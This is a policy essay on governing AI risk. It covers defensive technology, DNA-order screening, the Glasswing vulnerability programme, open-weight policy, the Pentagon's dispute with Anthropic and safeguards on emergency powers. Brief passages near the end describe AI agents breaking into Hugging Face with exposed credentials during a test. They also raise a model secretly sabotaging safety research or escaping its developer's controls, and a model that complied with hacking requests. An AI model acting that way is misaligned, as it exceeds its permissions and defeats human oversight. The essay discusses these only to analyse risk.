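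Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues set out the options more systematically in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They assume that an AI capability exists and has spread, and ask how society can reduce the harm. Suppose criminals use AI to attack a water company. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through a credible threat of prosecution. Defence makes the attempt fail, and remedy limits the damage afterwards, perhaps with spare pumps and a rapid repair plan. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions on AI, much as flood barriers complement cuts in carbon emissions.

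Adaptation can also be intrusive, however. Their examples include verifying that social media users are human, which brings back the identity checks that the strategy might have avoided. Scanning everyone's incoming messages for fraud would also protect people, but somebody's software would have to read the messages.

The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and political power, argues that people who care about liberty should be the strongest supporters of defensive technology, because it gives governments one less reason to centralise control of AI.

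### Screening DNA orders privately

Someone who wanted to build a virus from its published genetic sequence would probably order the DNA from a company that makes it. The company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Both the orders and the list need to be kept private, because an order may reveal a biotechnology firm's trade secret and a complete list of hazards would help terrorists choose what to order.

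SecureDNA, a nonprofit whose developers include biologists and cryptographers, offers a free system for screening DNA orders. The DNA maker has to see the order, but the screening service doesn't, and neither the maker nor its customer sees the list of hazardous sequences.

1. The maker's computer cuts the order into overlapping stretches of 30 letters and converts each stretch into a number. An order of 3,000 letters contains 2,971 such stretches.
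2. The computer disguises each number and sends it to several key servers. Each server holds one share of a secret key.
3. Each server transforms the disguised number with its share and returns the result. No server learns the stretch or the whole key.
4. The maker's computer combines the results and removes the disguise. This leaves a fingerprint that depends on both the stretch and the key.
5. The computer sends the fingerprint to a database of hazard fingerprints made with the same key. If one matches, the maker refuses the order unless the customer has a certificate permitting work on that hazard.

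The arithmetic also works with small numbers. Suppose a stretch becomes the number 3, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The maker's computer disguises the 3 by squaring it, and sends 9. Two servers hold the key shares 3 and 4, which add up to the whole key, 7. One returns 9³, which leaves 16, and the other returns 9⁴, which leaves 6. The maker's computer multiplies these to get 96, which leaves 4, and then undoes the squaring by raising 4 to the sixth power, which leaves 2. This works because the remainders of powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, so squaring 3 and later taking the sixth power, which together multiply the exponent by 12, has the same effect as multiplying it by 1. The result is the same as 3⁷, although no computer ever held the 7. The real system uses the same principle with vastly larger numbers.

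If fingerprints could be computed without the key, anyone with a copy of the database could compute them for every known virus and see which ones matched.

SecureDNA's developers tested their DNA screening system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. Such screening restricts only the few people who order something hazardous. But it protects the public only if nearly every DNA maker takes part, and The Intelligence Curse notes that screening is voluntary and covers mainly known pathogens. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that common screening software missed many of them. Updated software then caught most of the redesigned versions.

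The Intelligence Curse proposes that governments require DNA makers to identify their customers, and that AI estimate whether an unfamiliar sequence could cause a pandemic. The second proposal conflicts with how SecureDNA protects privacy, because matching fingerprints works only for sequences already on its list. SecureDNA can add predicted variants to the list, but software has to read an entirely new sequence to judge it, perhaps inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

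### Project Glasswing

The same AI model can help people attack software or defend it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in programs and write code that exploits them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software instead of releasing it. Anthropic called this form of tiered access Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

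Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier model's help. Anthropic also scanned open-source programs, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, and publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026).

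| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic's project reported it to maintainers, in 3,225 cases without outside review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a repair | 629 |

So maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. That is better than in May, when the Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 repairs for 1,596 reports, or about one in 16, but repairs are still slow. Anthropic says the limit is now people's capacity to check, report and fix flaws. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send fewer reports.

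The true number of repairs may be lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, could find only 217 in Anthropic's public ledger. He also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Garrity's earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), compared severity ratings for the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. Each false report takes time that a volunteer could have spent on a real flaw.

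Companies that repair their own code do much better. Microsoft has shipped more than 5,100 security fixes this year, including nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft averaged around 100 a month last year and credits AI for the increase.

But a patch protects only those who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports Google's finding that at least one group of attackers no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. A small clinic that installs patches once a month is therefore in more danger than before. It can reduce that danger by installing the most urgent patches first. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws that received an official number this year, only around 200 are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used.

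Early access also gives somebody the power to choose who is protected. Anthropic and OpenAI used to make that choice themselves. In July, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) carried a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. If the report is right, the administration could make a hospital network that has annoyed it wait longest for access, and no statute would give the network a right to complain.

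### The dispute over open weights

Resilience matters most for open-weight models, because no company can refuse their users' requests. That is also why people value them. A doctor can run one on her own machine without sending patients' records to anyone, a researcher can study how it works, and a start-up can alter it for an unusual purpose. No supplier can withdraw it later. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models also make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. In Pettit's terms, open models remove a doorkeeper, someone with the power to deny others access.

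Most people still cannot use the largest models privately, however. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. Most people who want to use such a model must rent it from a hosting company, which can see what they do unless it uses a safeguard such as a trusted execution environment (TEE).

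The main objection to publication is that the developer can't revoke access or update the safeguards afterwards, an argument that CEPA, a Washington think tank, attributes to Dario Amodei. Those safeguards are often weak already. An article in Just Security reports that when US government testers asked one DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, it complied every time. Leicht points out that even classifiers like Fable 5's wouldn't help, because users could train them away.

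Such findings don't show how much harm a particular release would do. Kapoor and co-authors argued in 2024 that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with search engines and existing open and closed models. An assessment should also consider existing defences and how easily people could strengthen them. Suppose there is already a 2.0% chance each year of a major attack on a power grid, and a new open model would raise it to 2.2%. The model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points, so blaming it for the whole 2.2% would exaggerate its effect elevenfold.

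Marginal risk has its own weakness because the baseline moves with each release. If ten developers in turn each raise the risk of an attack by a tenth, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but the risk will have grown from 2.0% to about 5.2%. Each can also claim that a rival would soon have published something similar. A regulator should therefore also consider the total risk, and compare each release with the risk at a fixed date as well as with the previous release.

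### American policy on open weights

The United States has not restricted open-weight models in general. On 4 August 2026, the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary government tests before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan would exempt open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the plan covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although officials might later ask to test an American open model if its abilities jumped.

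The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to prevent catastrophes, since open models are the one kind that developers can't correct after release. Officials want American open models to compete with Chinese ones, which are cheap and popular. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. In August, 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens (small pieces of text), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

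Several officials and legislators want to reduce that share. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The administration also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. By mid-November, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, officials had taken no punitive action but were discussing a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Congress has gone further for the military, with a defence bill that ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, according to Lawfare.

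These options differ in whom they restrict. A disclosure rule would burden a company such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses a Chinese model, but not a student who runs one at home. Liability for hosts would spare people who have their own hardware, but people who have to rent it might lose access. An Entity List ban could reach everyone, and officials could enforce it against home users only by finding out what was on their computers.

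Almost every large American AI company opposes general limits on open weights. Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. OpenAI and Google signed it late, and Anthropic did not sign at first but then said it also opposed a blanket ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objects that Anthropic still wants to ban everything that makes such models good. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that leading developers receive antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had assessed the risks. This would produce more open models than a ban and less danger than unchecked publication, provided the evaluators could block a release.

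### How long defenders have

After a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, defenders have until it appears in an open one to prepare for attackers whom no company can refuse to serve.

| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models and the frontier | About 3 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open and closed models | 4 to 8 months |
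| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese models and the American frontier | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The January 2026 estimate is relevant because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. It is longer than Epoch's earlier figure, probably because it includes 2023, when Chinese developers were further behind and the American company Meta published the best open models. All these estimates concern general ability, so the lag for a particular skill, such as exploiting software flaws, could be shorter or longer.

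Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, so if the lag is four to eight months, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early August and early December. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, just under 16 weeks after the announcement. According to another article in Just Security, K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks, but high general scores don't prove that it can write exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

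Such a lag is long enough to repair a single flaw. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks on average to patch, and by convention users then get around 45 days to update before anyone publishes the details. The whole process takes about two months if someone checks the report immediately, but usually nobody does. By November, more than 28,000 of Anthropic's findings had received no outside review and had not gone directly to maintainers. At their average pace since April, about 900 a month, the review firms would need two and a half years to clear that backlog. Paying for more reviewers would therefore do more for safety than finding more flaws.

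Within months, a hospital can require a second proof of identity at login, keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and install the updates it has postponed. It probably can't replace a scanner that runs on obsolete software in that time. Preparing for a biological attack takes even longer, so governments would have to install air filtration and wastewater monitoring before anyone knew which pathogen was coming.

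A legislature could lengthen the interval by making developers wait before publishing the weights of a model with new and dangerous abilities. Moonshot waited only 11 days between releasing K3 as a service and publishing its weights. A six-month delay would restrict everyone who wanted to run the model, but much less than a permanent ban, and defenders could use the model in the meantime. But an American law would not bind Moonshot, so a delay that applied only to American developers might just send their users to Chinese models.

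### Attacks that defences don't stop

Some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. No wall can protect a city from a nuclear bomb, and a person who releases a contagious virus needs to succeed only once, while a country has to protect its whole population. Supporters of resilience reply that no single defence has to be perfect. If DNA screening, early detection and clean indoor air each stopped nine in ten attacks, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. This assumes the defences fail independently, but an attacker skilled enough to design a virus that evades screening may also know how to delay its detection. Controls on materials and equipment will still be necessary for the most dangerous weapons.

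Protection also costs money, and the people who pay often didn't create the danger. The Atlantic Council reports that seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers handle the new reports. Divided among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, that would be about $18,000 each, much less than a programmer's annual salary. A government could cover the rest with taxes or a levy on frontier developers. Taxes restrict people's choices too, but they fall on everyone in small amounts and reveal nothing new about anyone's private life. Much of the spending would be worthwhile even without AI, because clean air helps prevent influenza and repaired software helps prevent theft.

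The most serious gap in this approach is loss of control inside a laboratory. If a model secretly sabotaged its developer's safety research or altered its successor's training, defenses at hospitals and power grids would not help. Hardened targets help only once a system acts outside the laboratory. They might well have helped in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed.

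An essay in Breakthrough Journal replies that this gap is small, arguing that every prominent incident has involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits, and that the more likely danger is what humans will do with the technology. The Hugging Face break-in did happen during such a test, but it still harmed another company, so that isn't very reassuring. Buterin does not rely on defence alone either. In case AI becomes dangerous faster than defences improve, he suggests giving international bodies the ability to cut the world's industrial-scale computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. That would leave home computers alone, but unlike air filters or software patches, it would give those bodies power over data centres.

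## Legal limits on the overseers

A rule that requires very little of people can still subject them to domination, in Pettit's sense, if it gives an official wide discretion. Suppose a law requires frontier developers only to send a safety agency a short report each year, but lets the agency suspend any developer whose report is "inadequate", without defining the word. A company that had refused to give the police its customers' conversations might then hand them over for fear that the agency would find its next report inadequate, so officials would have power over its users too.

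Audits, chip registers and safety reports can give somebody this kind of power. The American government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of its use, because officials had to file their internal papers in court.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human involvement. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

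A Pentagon spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. But the law may forbid less than this suggests. In an interview with Mounk, Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, explains that the government can often buy personal data it would need a warrant to collect, and that analysing the data doesn't legally count as surveillance. Following an ordinary family's movements this way used to be too expensive because a human analyst had to do it, but AI agents could do it for almost nothing.

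On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first would imply that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two separate statutes.

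The government mainly argued that a supplier must not be able to overrule the military during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call it for permission if they needed an exception to its rules, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, but agrees that invoking national security must not end judicial review.

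These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which everyone agreed it was free to do. They don't justify requiring a company that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then, the government no longer argued that Anthropic could tamper with a model already running on military systems. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models and that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them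 publicly, and had denied it a fair procedure.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute Lin considered covers sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers acts by "any person". The judges held, by two votes to one, that the government didn't have to show hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that they found it reasonable to fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, partly because it had refused some requests at another agency. They also thought Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its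 public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

The government therefore needs only one of its two statutes to keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts, though Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use that statute against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what officials want to do.

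On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

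Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Whatever the full court decides, any supplier that was considering raising them now knows what might follow. A clause against mass surveillance protects people who will never see the contract, and if companies become afraid to ask for one, those people lose that protection even though no law has changed.

### Export controls and informal pressure

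Earlier in 2026, the administration also applied export controls to an Anthropic model. Such controls require a company to get a licence before sending certain products or technology abroad. The government has an obvious interest in keeping a model that can write cyberattacks away from hostile states. But the Cato Institute complains that the administration gave little or no justification, so outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason or whether a narrower control would have worked.

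American export law makes it easy for officials to act without explaining their decisions. The Commerce Department can impose a licensing requirement by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022, and Congress has exempted export controls from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. Cato claims that a company can't challenge the administration's actions because officials needn't publish their reasons. That is much closer to the truth for export controls than for the Pentagon's designation, which Anthropic did challenge.

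The Cato Institute also reports that Michael has said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that didn't "cooperate". No statute defines cooperation, so a developer has to guess what officials want and how much will be enough. Cato calls this jawboning, which means using threats to get agreements that officials have no power to order. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) call the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and unconstitutional at worst. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court.

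Informal pressure can be illegal. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. But the victim has to prove coercion, and a developer that has given in has little reason to sue the government it wants to please.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September seems much milder than an export control. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce these promises in court. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* reports that Trump presented the accord as a way for the industry to police itself.

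The accord leaves companies freer, in Berlin's sense, than a licensing law would. But Cato objects that nobody has said which agency judges whether companies keep such commitments, or what counts as breaking them. This vagueness matters because the same administration controls the signatories' export licences and many of their contracts, so it could punish a company for breaking a promise that no court would enforce.

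Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, the other members are Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the task force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, so it would be due around the start of February 2027. The administration is avoiding heavier regulation on the grounds that it could help China overtake the United States. Clayton said, "The risk of not being first is high." The task force will also examine how companies report incidents and how the government could respond better under existing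 law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

The task force is not a regulator, and coordination is useful when several agencies deal with the same companies. Its membership is a concern, however, because the official who wrote the memo against Anthropic now serves with the head of the intelligence services and the chairman of an agency that is reportedly investigating OpenAI. Each could use information that a company gave another member for a different purpose, and no statute specific to the task force prohibits this.

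### What each safeguard would prevent

Published criteria prevent officials from choosing a target and then looking for a reason. For instance, a law might let an agency suspend a model only if tests show that it can attack a power grid without human help. A company whose model couldn't do that could criticise the agency without risking suspension. The criteria have to be narrow, since a phrase like "any person" covers everyone. But narrow criteria will miss some new dangers, so the agency needs a way to add to them, such as public rules that apply only to later cases.

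Written reasons make it harder for officials to change their story. Michael told the California court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates to the model. One of the statutes required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. He sent six committees identical letters saying that no such measures were available, without discussing any. A duty to give reasons achieves little unless somebody can reject a response that doesn't explain the decision.

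Courts can suspend the government's measures, and in this case Judge Lin did so fairly quickly, on 26 March, 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them. Anthropic had expected to lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in force. A start-up with one large customer might not have survived 27 days. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, and the D.C. Circuit treated the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice as a harmless error. Congress could make any designation without advance notice void. For real emergencies, it could let an official act first and justify the decision to a judge within a few days.

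Separating safety testing from policing and intelligence makes people more willing to admit mistakes. American pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could take away their licences, so since 1976 they have been able to report them to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. AI engineers may be just as reluctant to tell an inspector about an agent's escape if a prosecutor will read the report.

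Separation also prevents a conflict of interest like Michael's. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment himself while negotiating the contract. Leicht wants to divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. But separation might leave an inspector who learns of a planned attack unable to tell the police. A narrow exception for imminent danger to life would deal with most such cases.

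Limits on reusing data stop records collected for safety from being used to investigate people. A register of who rents large numbers of chips could help tax inspectors, immigration officers or a president looking for his critics' donors. A statute could allow officials to use the register only to find unreported training runs, require them to delete old entries, and exclude anything else they found from court. It would also have to stop other agencies from buying the same information from a broker. The most reliable limit is for the government not to collect the records, because the other limits are hard to enforce when whoever checks for misuse also has to see the records and therefore needs oversight too.

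### The arithmetic of shared control

A law can also require several officials to agree before anyone uses a dangerous power, such as shutting down a data centre or opening a company's encrypted logs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given official is corrupt. If one official controls the power, the chance of abuse is 10%. If three of five must agree, and each is corrupt independently of the others, abuse requires at least three corrupt officials:

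- Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

The total is about 0.86%, less than a tenth of the risk with one official.

But the same rule applies when the power is needed. Suppose a model really is escaping from its developer, and each of the five officials has a 70% chance of recognising the danger and voting to act.

| Votes needed | Chance that abuse succeeds | Chance that a needed action passes |
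|---|---|---|
| One official decides alone | 10% | 70% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

With these numbers, requiring three votes is better than relying on one official, both for preventing abuse and for allowing needed actions, because the group corrects individual mistakes. Requiring all five votes makes abuse almost impossible but blocks five out of six needed actions. The advantage of requiring three votes depends on the officials usually being right. If the evidence were so confusing that each official had only a 40% chance of recognising the danger, the group would act 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single official.

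Vacancies have a similar effect. If two of the five posts were empty and the law still required three votes, all three remaining officials would have to agree, and the chance of a needed action passing would fall from 84% to 34%. A president could disable the group by refusing to fill empty posts.

The low risk of abuse depends on the officials being independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all five obey the president who appointed them, and a 10% chance that the president is corrupt. Each official is still 10% likely to support an abuse, but the chance that it succeeds rises from 0.86% to 5.4%. If they always obey the president, the chance of success is 10%, the same as if he decided alone.

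The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic shows how this can happen. Several officials took part, including two who signed a joint recommendation, and each was formally a check on the others. But Hegseth had announced the result before any of them wrote anything. Michael finished his memo on the next business day, and the designation followed a day later. A dissenting official would have had to publicly contradict the secretary and the president.

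A legislature can reduce this problem by having different institutions choose the officials. For example, the president might appoint one, each party's leaders in Congress another, and the courts the remaining two. Long fixed terms would also help, if the president couldn't dismiss the officials early. Their judgements still wouldn't be fully independent, because all five might read the same alarming news or rely on the same mistaken test. A power as intrusive as reading everybody's conversations might be too dangerous even with a 0.86% risk of abuse each year, or about 16% over 20 years.

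### Do emergency powers lapse?

The permanent authoritarian rule that Caplan fears could begin with a temporary power that nobody ended. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows in each crisis and never shrinks all the way back, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. Higgs was concerned more with powers and precedents than with spending. For instance, in 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks using a 1917 law on trade with wartime enemies. Higgs thought crises also change people's beliefs, so they accept controls they would once have resisted.

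The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that any general mechanism makes emergency powers permanent, and point out that wartime restrictions on civil liberties have often ended with the war. Congress repealed the Sedition Act of 1918 within about two years of the armistice, and American courts later became much more protective of dissent. Governments also grow for reasons other than emergencies. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state, relative to its economy, than the United States did.

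More recent emergency powers have varied widely in how long they lasted. Governments lifted nearly all their pandemic lockdowns within about three years, but the national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later because each president renewed it. One plausible explanation is that people notice a lockdown and want it to end, while few notice an old emergency declaration. If that is right, secret surveillance is the kind of power most likely to last.

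The best evidence on secret surveillance comes from the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records, which began after the September 2001 attacks. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006, a secret court approved the programme more than 30 times after hearing only from the government. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the programme after Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

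The board's 2014 report found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The government had been telling the public that the programme was vital, and the board had access to the classified evidence for that claim. The programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, but he had sent money to a Somali militant group and wasn't planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Defenders could say that a few years without a success prove little about a programme meant to prevent rare attacks. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that the statute didn't authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The dissenters thought the government's reading of the statute was reasonable.

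An expiry date eventually helped to end the bulk collection of phone records. The statute had always included one, but Congress had extended it several times while most of the public knew nothing about the programme. Another deadline in June 2015 forced Congress to vote again, and this time it ended the collection and left the records with the phone companies. It let the replacement power lapse in 2020. Expiry dates therefore work best when legislators have to vote in public and can see what the power has achieved. A law on AI could require an independent report on results several months before each vote.

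The body that writes the report also needs protection. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the privacy board's three Democratic members, leaving it too few members to issue such a report.

Lawmakers can also create a power that takes effect only when someone shows that a specified danger exists. For example, a safety agency might be allowed to halt a model's training only after independent tests found that the model could escape its developer's controls. The agency could halt only that model, for 60 days, and a court would have to approve any extension. Before such a finding, the agency could test models but would have no sanction to threaten companies with. Unlike Bostrom's surveillance system, it would also have no cameras for officials to misuse before a crisis.

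The main weakness of a conditional power is that officials may declare the condition met when it isn't. American emergency economic powers require an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but the president decides whether there is one. A test result is harder to invent, especially if the agency that wants the power doesn't run the test. The condition could also be met too late, because a model that can escape may do so before anyone finishes testing it. The law therefore has to require testing before there is proof of danger, even if it lets officials halt training only once there is proof.
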